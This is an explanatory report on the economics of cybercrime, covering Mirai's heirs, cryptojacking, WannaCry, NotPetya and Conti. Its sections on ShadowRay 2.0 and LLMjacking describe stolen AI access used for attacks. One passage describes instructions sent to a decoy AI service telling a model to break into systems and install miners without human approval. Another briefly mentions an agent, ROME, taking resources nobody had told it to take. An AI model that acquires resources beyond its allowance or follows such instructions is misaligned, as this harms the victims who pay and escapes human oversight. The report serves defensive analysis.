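Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, which suggests many separate operators. These operators competed for the same devices and sometimes attacked one another. Of 484 addresses that had sent out attack orders, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. A later study, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, recorded 300 million attempted break-ins on 7,500 decoy devices and found that developers of this kind of malware adopted their competitors' strategies over time. Herley had argued that a successful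 mass attack attracts imitators who drive down its returns, and Mirai's imitators did not have to work out the method for themselves.

Some operators stopped using the devices for attacks and instead rented out the victims' internet connections. A criminal who sends traffic through a household router looks like an ordinary resident, so shops and advertisers are less likely to block the traffic and investigators are less likely to find its source. The industry calls such a connection a "residential proxy". The click-fraud botnet was an early example. The Justice Department's *Government's Motion for Downward Departure* (2018) describes other criminals using similar botnets for credit-card and advertising fraud. In some cases, the traffic had cost internet companies hundreds of thousands of dollars.

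### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru is a descendant of Mirai that security researchers first identified in 2024. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, and its operators keep looking for new flaws instead of relying only on old passwords. Kimwolf, a related botnet that targets Android devices, appeared in October 2025. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), a review by the internet-scanning company Censys, Kimwolf spread through residential proxy networks. These networks already provided a way into people's homes, which Kimwolf's operators used to reach other devices on the same home network that outsiders could not normally contact.

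Akamai, which helped the authorities fight the two botnets, estimated that they had between 1 million and 4 million devices and said that their attacks exceeded 30 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs's site. Like the makers of Mirai, the operators acted mainly as suppliers. They sold access to the devices for various crimes, CyberScoop reported, and some of the attacks came with demands for money.

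On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had compromised more than 3 million devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that American investigators used seizure warrants to take domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

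The operation disrupted the botnets briefly. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers were still active afterwards, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation. That count comes from a public database that anyone can contribute to, so the increase may partly reflect closer attention.

Censys also cites figures from Nokia's Deepfield team, which took part in the operation. Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million, but record-breaking attacks became less frequent. One likely reason is that no single operator now controls most of the devices. The servers that managed rented household connections moved elsewhere and returned to their earlier numbers within weeks.

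GameOver Zeus did not recover after police took over its network, but seizing Aisuru's servers left millions of vulnerable devices for the next operator to infect. Many of them will stay vulnerable because manufacturers build products on software that came with the chips and often never update it. In July 2026, Censys counted more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Owners usually cannot replace Boa themselves, and manufacturers no longer issue updates for older products.

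## Cryptojacking from Smominru to hijacked AI clusters

Unlike Mirai's creators, criminals who steal processing power can use it themselves, because certain calculations earn cryptocurrency no matter whose computer does them. Cryptojacking therefore needs no money mules, ransom notes or customers.

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records transactions in batches called blocks. In mining, computers race to solve a mathematical puzzle for each new block, and the winner earns new coins. A single home computer would almost never win, so miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the reward according to how much each contributed. A computer that joins gives the pool an identifier, usually the address of the wallet that should receive its share. Cryptojackers put their own wallet address in the malware, and the pool pays them for their victims' work. Victims don't have to approve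 anything, and may notice only a slower computer and a higher electricity bill.

### Why criminals moved from Bitcoin to Monero

*Botcoin* (Huang et al., 2014) was the first large-scale study of the early mining botnets, which mined bitcoin. According to a UC San Diego news release, most of the major operators were already well known for other malware, and they collected from a few hundred to a few thousand bitcoins between December 2011 and November 2013. At the September 2013 price of about $120, 1,000 bitcoins were worth $120,000. The ZeroAccess botnet mined on at least 2,600 computers in the United States alone. For most of these operators, mining was probably an extra source of income from machines they had already infected.

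Once manufacturers began selling chips built only for Bitcoin mining, ordinary computers could no longer compete. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil looked up Bitcoin wallets they had found in malware and counted less than $5,000 in mining income (*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, 2019).

Monero, which appeared in 2014, uses a puzzle that needs memory as well as processing speed, so specialised chips have much less of an advantage. Its developers also changed the calculation from time to time, which discouraged companies from designing a chip around any one version. Monero's records also hide the information that let researchers follow CryptoLocker's ransoms through Bitcoin's public records. Among the malware samples in which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found wallets for either currency, those mining Monero outnumbered those mining Bitcoin by about eight to one.

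Honest miners profit only if their coins are worth more than the electricity and equipment. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* points out that thieves leave both costs to the victim. Even a slow machine is therefore worth infecting if doing so costs almost nothing.

### Smominru and the income from one machine

Smominru was a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows computers, most of them probably servers, that mined Monero. The security company Proofpoint tracked it from May 2017 into early 2018 and described it in *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*. It spread mainly through EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that worked without the victim opening anything. Proofpoint saw at least 25 machines, all apparently on one network, attacking new targets, which suggests that a small set of dedicated machines, rather than victims' computers,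 did much of the spreading.

Mining pools often publish their payments to each wallet, so Proofpoint could look up the botnet's income. The botnet was mining about 24 Monero a day, worth about $8,500, and had mined about 8,900 in all, worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million.

$8,500 a day ÷ 526,000 machines = 1.6 cents per machine per day

That is about $5.90 a year. The figure could be somewhat higher, because the botnet may have lost a third of its machines around the time of the count. If the remaining two-thirds mined the 24 Monero, each machine earned 2.4 cents a day. The botnet had also mined faster in the past. One of its wallets received about 6,800 Monero between September 2017 and 13 January 2018, or at least 50 a day, although each coin was worth less for much of that time.

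The security firm Talos had estimated, according to SecurityWeek, that a criminal with 1,000 machines would make around $90,000 a year. That is 25 cents per machine per day, about 15 times what Smominru earned per machine. Talos added that botnets of millions of machines could bring in more than $100 million a year, which would take about 17 million machines at Smominru's rate. Talos may have assumed faster computers that mined around the clock.

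Smominru took about 11 months to earn $5.50 from one machine, which was CryptoLocker's average per machine. But mining malware displays no ransom demand, so it can keep earning until somebody notices it. At Smominru's rate, a criminal who bought infected machines at the market price of less than 20 cents each would have earned back the purchase price in about 12 days.

Proofpoint does not say how many people ran Smominru. Ten people working full time for eight months would have put in about 14,000 hours and, on the lower estimate of the botnet's total income, made about $200 an hour. Most of the operators' work that Proofpoint could see was upkeep. With the Shadowserver Foundation and abuse.ch, another security organisation, Proofpoint redirected some infected machines to servers under the researchers' control. It also asked MineXMR, the pool that Smominru used, to ban the botnet's wallet,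 which the pool did several days later. The operators registered new domains, switched to a new wallet at the same pool and regained about two-thirds of their former mining speed.

Smominru's operators were still active in September 2019. Schick (2019) reported that a quarter of the victims in one investigation had been infected more than once, probably because they had removed the malware without fixing the flaw that let it in.

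### A few campaigns took most of the money

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the pools' records to measure mining malware in general. They collected 4.5 million malware files dating from 2007 to 2019 and kept the 1.2 million related to mining. By examining the files and running some of them in isolation, they identified the wallets and pools that the malware used. They then collected the pools' records of payments to each wallet.

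A single criminal may use many wallets and many versions of a program, so the researchers grouped files into campaigns. They linked two files if, for example, both paid into the same wallet, came from the same server or arrived with the same installer. Some free mining programs spend part of their time mining for their developers. The researchers excluded 14 of these developers' wallets, which would otherwise have merged unrelated criminals into one campaign.

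"A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem" (2019) found payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 coins worth about $58 million, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. Ten campaigns mined 60% of those coins, and the largest mined 22%, worth about $20 million.

| Monero mined | Campaigns | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 90% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 7% |
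| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 1% |

At $54 a coin, the average price that the researchers used when they had no exact date, 100 Monero was worth $5,400. Nine in ten campaigns therefore earned less than that. (Their text says 99% earned under 100 Monero, but their own table gives 90%.)

The dollar amounts depend heavily on when the coins are valued. One campaign mined 32,886 Monero, worth $53,000 when the pools paid them out, while another mined 22,520 worth $5 million. Nobody knows when, or whether, the criminals sold their coins. The total is incomplete because nearly 5,000 of the identifiers in the malware belonged to accounts at a pool that doesn't publish its payments. It could also be too high if some criminals used the same wallet to mine on their own computers, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

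The concentration makes sense because almost anyone could start a campaign. Sellers on criminal forums charged an average of $35 for a disguised Monero miner, and one service charged $13. Herley's point about imitators seems to fit most of the 2,235 campaigns. The exceptions usually started early and lasted a long time. Eight of the 15 largest ran for four years or more, while 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year. A few of the largest ran for a long time with little infrastructure of their own.

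Monero's developers may have interrupted these campaigns more than any deliberate effort to stop them. They changed the currency's mining algorithm in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. Honest miners only had to install an update, but cryptojackers had to update every infected machine, or pay again if they had used someone else's botnet to install the miner. After the April change, 28% of the campaigns were still active, falling to 11% after October and 3.5% after March.

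Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that the changes stopped most campaigns. The figures don't quite establish that, because they also count campaigns that would have ended anyway, and some operators may have been slow to update. The changes also did little for the victims, because miners that nobody had updated kept running on their computers and using electricity for calculations that no longer earned anything.

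Wallet bans had a smaller effect. The researchers reported the largest campaign's wallets in September 2018, and one pool banned two of them the next month. The operator moved to another pool, but income fell considerably after both the ban and the October change.

### What the victim pays

When a thief uses computers that a company rents from a cloud provider, the company pays for the computing. In its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022), the cloud security company Sysdig attributed more than $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a criminal group that specialised in cloud systems. Sysdig estimated that mining it had cost the victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every $1 that the group earned.

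Mining is a very inefficient use of rented servers because cloud providers charge for reliability, storage, networking and flexibility, none of which helps a miner. About 98% of what TeamTNT's victims lost brought the thieves nothing, whereas a bank thief who uses a mule gains roughly what someone else loses. Lang (2022) noted in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* that TeamTNT's full impact was unknowable, so the ratio covers only the coins and machines that Sysdig could identify. The ratio is a poor guide to Smominru, whose victims, as far as anyone can tell, mostly owned their machines or rented them at a fixed price.

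Even so, the ratio means that a thief with access to an expensive machine gains by finding a better use for it than mining. The machines companies rent for AI are among the most expensive.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Companies often do AI work on clusters, groups of machines that share one job, and many manage them with a free program called Ray. Ray accepts work without a password from anyone who can reach its control interface. Security databases list this as a flaw, but Ray's maintainers consider it a design choice, so they tell users to keep Ray on a closed network instead of changing it in an update.

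Many users put Ray on the open internet anyway. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 200,000 reachable Ray servers, compared with a few thousand when their company, Oligo Security, reported the first attacks on Ray in March 2024. Some of the 200,000 are decoys, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable.

In November 2025, Oligo found a group hijacking these clusters to mine Monero, possibly since September 2024. After getting into one machine, the malware used Ray's own scheduling system to run on every other machine in the cluster, then used the cluster to search for other clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, but in their account a newly found cluster first connected back to the attackers, who then sent it the full program. They do not say whether a person was involved in sending it. If the attackers' server sent it automatically,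 the campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, spread in much the same way as Mirai.

A language model probably wrote the code, as Lumelsky and Elbaz inferred from its style. It contained formal explanatory comments, needless status messages and careful error handling, which are common in the output of language models and unusual in code that criminals write for their own use. One comment read "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", as if someone had asked for that change and the model had recorded the request. Later versions included a long list of changes with headings in capital letters. At one point the attackers removed all the comments, and the researchers thought they had probably used a language model for that too.

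This evidence is circumstantial, because Oligo did not recover any prompts and a careful programmer can also write explanatory notes. The signs are stronger together, and the note about warnings is hard to explain any other way. But they concern only who wrote the code. Oligo's account does not show a language model choosing targets or directing the attack while it ran.

According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the model helped the attackers revise their methods faster. When their programs failed, Ray's interface showed them the error messages, and they corrected the programs and tried again. They kept the code on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and infected machines fetched the latest version every 15 minutes, so an improvement could reach the whole botnet within hours. But Oligo did not measure how long revisions took with or without a model, and Smominru's operators had also adapted quickly. The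 initial break-in used code that others had already published, and the mining programs were existing free software. The model most likely reduced the human hours spent on building and upkeep, while the hours spent on each victim were already close to zero.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz took the speed as a sign that the campaign was automated, but a person could also open an account in two hours.

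One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 machines that would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Oligo does not give the attackers' total earnings, but at one point they ranked first among more than 100 miners in a pool. At TeamTNT's ratio of earnings to computing cost, the attackers would have made about $57,000 a year from this cluster, or $155 a day, and would have needed about 55 such clusters to match Smominru's earnings. The comparison is rough because the ratio comes from different machines and an earlier coin price.

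Rival groups competed for the same machines, and the malware shut down other miners and blocked the pools they used. The attackers could also have taken more than computing power. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, AI models and data, and others held passwords to databases and cloud accounts.

### LLMjacking, the theft of paid access to AI

The AI itself may be the most valuable thing a thief can take from a company's AI systems. Security companies call the theft of access to someone else's AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models. Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads or writes, and a customer's program identifies itself with a secret key. Anyone with the key can use the model while the customer pays. Thieves find keys that developers have accidentally published with their code, steal them with malware or buy them from other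 criminals.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some thieves wanted free use of the models for themselves, while others sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people a provider had banned. By then, stolen use of the most advanced models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) examined cases investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response firm. One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single company, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) puts the price of a legitimate plan at $100 to $250 a month and links the case to more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. CrowdStrike reported a faster theft,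 with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

The $1 million is the victim's loss. The reseller would have needed nearly 17,000 customers paying for a month to collect that much. As in mining, the thieves probably earned far less than the victim lost, though nobody has published a ratio like TeamTNT's. The reseller did have an advantage over a miner, because its customers wanted exactly what the victim had paid for, while a miner turns expensive computing into a small number of coins.

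Reselling AI access requires customers, which cryptojacking did not. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a market of "transfer stations", which sell cheap access to several AI models, often through Chinese shopping sites. Many of their customers are developers looking for a lower price. A few free programs handle most of the routine work, including billing and switching between keys, so resellers do less daily work than Mirai's authors and the booter operators did.

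Unit 42 saw thieves add stolen access to a transfer station within minutes, and in some cases charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone intervened. Victims have little chance of getting the money back. Many providers set no limit on use by default, so Unit 42 and Google recommend spending limits. These limits cap the loss but do not stop thieves from taking another company's key.

Some thieves use the stolen models to run attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three separate operators connected their tools to the company's decoy AI servers between March and May 2026. Two of the tools were designed to test systems for weaknesses with little human direction. In June, Sysdig recorded a similar tool, which ran for about eight and a half hours and returned two days later. In such attacks, the victim pays for the model's decisions as well as the computing, and the provider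 cannot stop the attacker by closing the attacker's own account.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the clearest link with cryptojacking. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack tool sent it instructions telling the model to find new targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions also covered about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet.

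If a real model had followed the instructions, stolen computing power would have run an agent that stole more computing power. The human work would have been mostly writing the instructions, and the agent would have chosen many of the steps. But people still chose the aim, whereas ROME, another AI agent, took resources nobody had told it to take. The decoy carried out none of the instructions, so they show what the operators wanted but not what the agent could do. Researchers in Toronto tested something closer to a complete cycle, a worm driven by a language model, but only in a laboratory.

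The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests while Symantec monitored it, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. One request, which arrived a day after the agent's instructions, contained a script to install a Monero miner and appeared to be meant for servers that manage cameras.

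## WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself

WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, using EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that also spread Smominru. Nobody had to choose the victims, break into their machines or send them ransom demands. Victims paid only about $86,000 in ransoms, but the outbreak probably did at least $1 billion of damage.

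### A spy agency's exploit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had the EternalBlue exploit by 2012 at the latest and used it for spying for at least five years. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, cites a press report that NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch, or software fix, on 14 March. Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* notes that Microsoft, unusually, did not credit anyone with finding the flaw. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry appeared four weeks later.

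In February, researchers had found an earlier version of the ransomware that could not spread by itself. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), from the security company whose researcher later interrupted the outbreak, describes the original as "a humble ransomware". The ransomware's makers turned it into a worm by adding the NSA's exploit.

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, giving the attacker the highest level of control over the machine. Each infected computer then searched its own network and random internet addresses for others with the same flaw and infected them too. Mirai had needed a central server to install its malware on each new device, but computers infected with WannaCry installed it on others directly.

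WannaCry reached about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that infections doubled every 1.2 hours, about as fast as Mirai's did at first. At that rate, infections would grow only about 57-fold in seven hours, so WannaCry must have started from thousands of machines or spread much faster early on.

### The kill switch

Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to connect to a gibberish web address and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, registered the address for a small fee while gathering information about the outbreak. From then on, newly infected machines that could reach the address did not lock their files.

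Nobody outside the group that made WannaCry knows why the check was there. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) suggests it may have been a way to detect when researchers were running the program in an isolated test system. Hutchins thinks WannaCry escaped before its makers had finished it. Halstead and Righetti add that the makers may have wanted some control over its spread.

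The kill switch did not end WannaCry completely. Some firewall operators and internet providers blocked the kill switch's address, which left the computers behind them at greater risk. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports that the malware was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years later. Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in its first two weeks. The number of computers protected must be lower, because the estimate counts some machines more than once.

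Hospitals in England had already lost access to their systems. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services were disrupted. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down their own email as a precaution. The health service estimated that it cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. Officials told the auditors that no health service organisation had paid the ransom.

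### 37 cents a machine

In the ransom note, the attackers demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days, and threatened to delete the files after seven. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* reports a manual check of all 341 payments to WannaCry's addresses, which found 238 that matched these demands, 192 for $300 and 46 for $600. Those 238 payments were worth $86,077 at bitcoin's price on the days they were made.

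$86,077 ÷ 230,000 machines = 37 cents per machine

238 payments ÷ 230,000 machines = 0.1%

Other published totals are higher, mostly because they value the same coins differently or include payments that may not have been ransoms. All 341 payments came to about $99,500. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) gives an independent estimate of $102,703. The Register's *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (2017) values the coins at $142,361 on 3 August, when the attackers emptied the wallets. Halstead and Righetti give $250,000, which would mean about $4,700 a coin and probably reflects a later price.

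| | Machines | Income | Income per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLocker | 545,000 | about $3 million | $5.50 |
| Smominru | 526,000 | $2.8–3.6 million | $5.30–$6.80 |
| WannaCry | 230,000 | $86,000 | $0.37 |

Smominru also used EternalBlue, and its operators made at least 30 times as much money as WannaCry's makers.

A programming error explains much of the difference from CryptoLocker. Like CryptoLocker's makers, WannaCry's makers meant to create a separate bitcoin address for each victim, but because of the error every victim saw one of the same three addresses. The attackers therefore had no ready way to match a payment to a computer, and paying seldom restored files. Victims who learned this had little reason to pay. Payments peaked at 70 on Monday 15 May, the first working day after the outbreak.

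WannaCry's victims were also poor targets for ransom. The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic* notes that most were large organisations, which often have backups or keep their data on a central server. The ransom was the same for every victim. A hospital turning away patients might have paid far more than $300 for a working key, but nobody was there to set a higher price or answer its questions.

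If 1.3% of victims had paid, the same share as with CryptoLocker, WannaCry would have collected about $1.1 million, still far less than Smominru earned.

The attackers' next problem was that many people were watching their three Bitcoin addresses. A Quartz journalist had set up a Twitter account that announced every payment, and according to Meyer (2017), in *WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers’ Bitcoin Wallets*, few people expected the attackers to move the money. They moved it after nearly three months. According to US investigators quoted in PYMNTS's *North Korean Hackers Paid Using A Bitcoin Wallet*, the coins went through cryptocurrency exchanges, where the attackers converted them into Monero. It is unclear whether they ever turned the Monero into money they could spend.

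American prosecutors blame WannaCry on a hacking team that works for the North Korean government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. They also blame the team for a theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which Halstead and Righetti put at $81 million. That targeted theft brought in more than 900 times as much as WannaCry's ransoms.

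Halstead and Righetti guess that building WannaCry, apart from the exploit, took one person between three and 25 months. If so, the ransoms came to about $20 to $170 per hour of work. This leaves out the NSA's work on the exploit, EternalBlue, which the attackers got for free. Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that EternalBlue cost between $182,000 and $910,000 to develop. Even the lowest figure is about twice what WannaCry earned, so WannaCry would have lost money if its makers had paid to develop the exploit.

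### How much damage it did

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total damage, so they made two rough ones. The first starts with a study that put the cost to English hospital care at about £6 million. They scaled this up to the whole health service and then to the world, which gave about $1 billion. They call the assumptions highly subjective and say they have little confidence in the result. Their upper limit of $4 billion assumes that each infection cost about $17,000, the same as an infection by NotPetya, a more destructive worm.

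At $1 billion, WannaCry did about $11,600 of damage for every dollar of ransom. The figure for TeamTNT's cloud mining was $53.

Halstead and Righetti also estimate that WannaCry would have reached about 24 million computers if there had been no kill switch and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another eight hours. If damage had grown in proportion, it would have totaled $210 billion. They think that total is too high, because people would have disconnected their machines, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Their own estimate for a worst case in 2017 is around $100 billion. At 37 cents a machine, the attackers would have earned only about $9 million from 24 million infections.

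### NotPetya, a worm built to destroy

On 27 June 2017, a second worm, NotPetya, used EternalBlue. It also displayed a ransom note, but the note was probably a disguise, because nobody could have decrypted the files. Halstead and Righetti attribute NotPetya to Russian state hackers who wanted to damage Ukraine.

The hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and spread NotPetya through the program. NotPetya then moved only within networks, not across the open internet, which kept most of the damage in Ukraine. But many foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their business. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and NotPetya spread from that computer to Maersk's networks elsewhere. It also hit companies in Russia.

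*Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* found that NotPetya's address received $11,458. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, so it earned less than two cents per machine, roughly what Smominru earned from one machine in a day.

The damage was probably around $10 billion. The main evidence is a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti consider the only one with a published method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses of eight firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared companies that depended on those firms with similar companies that did not, and found that the dependent companies lost $7.3 billion in revenue. Competitors may have gained some of those sales, which would make the loss to the world as a whole smaller. But the study leaves out Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters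 of the infections were in Ukraine. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion.

NotPetya was much better suited to its purpose than WannaCry was, because its makers had nothing left to do once it had wrecked a computer. WannaCry's makers still had to persuade victims to pay, identify the payments, return the files and launder the coins, and a mistake in identifying the payments ruined the rest.

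### Why large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti use researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of very damaging cyberattacks, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004. Individuals released at least three of these and probably five more, and nobody knows who released four others. Of the four later worms, criminal groups released Storm Worm (2007) and Conficker (2008), and states released WannaCry and NotPetya.

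The list is better evidence of the trend than of the damage. It includes only attacks with a public claim of more than $800 million in losses, and many of those claims are unreliable. For example, some sources put the cost of the 1999 Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while its creator's plea agreement gives a figure of more than $80 million.

Most early worms could not have made money for anyone. Slammer, which infected more than 75,000 database servers in 2003, had no harmful function beyond spreading. It spread fast because each infected server sent out so much traffic, and that traffic caused all the damage. Nobody gained control of the servers or demanded anything from their owners.

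Conficker was far larger, with about 10 million computers, and the Ukrainian criminals behind it did want money. But it spread further than they had intended and drew so much attention from security researchers that it became "too hot to use", a phrase Halstead and Righetti quote. The group never used it for a significant attack. At the market price of less than 20 cents a machine, the botnet would have been worth at most $2 million. The case fits Herley's point that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders.

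Defences also improved, partly in response to the early worms. Most of those had spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were catching more than 90% of junk mail. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003. The next year it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Malware became more work to write as well. A study that Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that ILOVEYOU, a worm from 2000, took two weeks of one person's work. The average for all malware in the study rose from about one month in 2000 to ten months in 2018.

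These changes made it harder for worms to spread between well-maintained Windows computers. Worms that could shut down large companies declined, but the changes did little to protect cameras and routers. Mirai, which is not on Johansmeyer's list, infected more devices in 2016 than WannaCry did a year later.

### The exploit as bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that such worms are rare mainly because the "elite exploits" they need are rare. These exploits work without any action by the victim, let the attacker remotely run any program with at least administrator privileges, and affect software on more than 10 million systems. If they are right, anything that made such exploits easy to develop would make large, destructive worms much more likely.

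Their best evidence is the Shadow Brokers' leak, which they treat as a natural experiment. The list has no major worms from 2009 to 2016, then two within about ten weeks of the leak. Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools. It had no destructive function, and its author shut it down within weeks.

Prices are also evidence that hobbyists cannot write elite exploits. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, while ransomware like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. If hobbyists could write elite exploits, supply would be large and the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also searched a Google database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025, none of them developed by ordinary criminals. They describe the search, which used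 an AI model, as preliminary, and it would miss exploits that nobody has detected.

The evidence about labour is weaker. Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five people worked on EternalBlue for a year, and they compare this with their guesses for the rest of WannaCry.

| Months of one person's work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| The rest of WannaCry | 3 | 12 | 25 |

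Using the middle estimates, the exploit took three times as much work as everything else, though the ranges overlap. The NSA's people were probably also more skilled, which the table does not show. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters, mainly about how much AI would raise the risk, and most of them also thought the exploit was the harder part.

The leak is also evidence against the argument. Anyone could download EternalBlue, and many individuals would presumably have liked to release a famous worm, but the two most damaging worms came from governments. Even North Korea's team made serious mistakes. So the work beyond the exploit may be difficult too, although attackers had only a few months before most people installed the patch.

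Criminals may also have had the skill but not wanted the attention. The case of Smominru suggests this, since its operators used the leaked exploit on more than twice as many machines as WannaCry infected and chose a program that victims might not notice. But they had less to build than WannaCry's makers, because they seem to have spread it mostly from their own machines.

The leak may also have mattered because it gave Russia an exploit that it had little reason to keep secret, since Microsoft had already patched the flaw. Russia could probably develop elite exploits itself, but using one in a worm would reveal it and ruin it for spying. Whether Russia lacked the ability to build such exploits or wanted to protect its own, they were too scarce for even a powerful state to waste.

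### Why a patch stops a worm

WannaCry could enter a computer only through flaws that Microsoft had patched 59 days before the outbreak. The National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version too old to receive regular updates. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so installing the update would have protected them. Blocking the relevant traffic from the internet would also have protected them.

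A patch also protects computers that don't have it. Suppose each infected machine would infect five others on average if nobody had the patch. If 60% of computers have it, each infected machine infects two others on average, and the outbreak still grows. If 90% have it, each infects half a machine on average, and the outbreak dies out even though 10% of computers are still vulnerable.

NotPetya also spread by collecting passwords from the memory of infected computers and using them to log in to others on the same network, including computers with the patch. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a whole company. But this method worked only where a stolen password was valid, so it did not help NotPetya reach unrelated companies.

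A worm like WannaCry cannot find a new flaw once the one it exploits is patched. Its makers can release another version, but they would need another exploit to do so, and one as powerful as EternalBlue is hard to get. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* contrasts WannaCry with a laboratory worm that devises a different attack for each computer it reaches, so patching any single flaw would not stop it.

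## Conti and ransomware run as a business

Conti was a ransomware group that broke into organisations one at a time between 2020 and 2022 and bargained with each over the ransom. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021. That is about 2,000 times what WannaCry collected, but Conti had about 100 people on its payroll.

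Most of what outsiders know about Conti comes from a leak. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the group declared support for the Russian government, and within days a Twitter account began publishing its internal chats, about 168,000 messages going back to June 2020. Gray, Cable and colleagues consider the chats genuine, partly because they contain Bitcoin addresses that researchers had already linked to Conti. However, in *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) found a gap of about ten weeks from November 2020 and suggest that the leaker may have removed incriminating messages.

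### A payroll and a five-day week

Conti's staff worked from 10:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, five days a week, and were paid on the 15th and 30th of each month, according to Fokker and Tologonov (2022), who analysed the chats for the security company Trellix. A recruiter assured a new programmer that he would have weekends, holidays and sick days. Check Point Research describes offices, bonuses and team leaders who reported to upper management. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the personnel department was constantly interviewing candidates.

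One manager, known as Mango, sent the group's leader, Stern, a monthly budget for his part of the organisation:

| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
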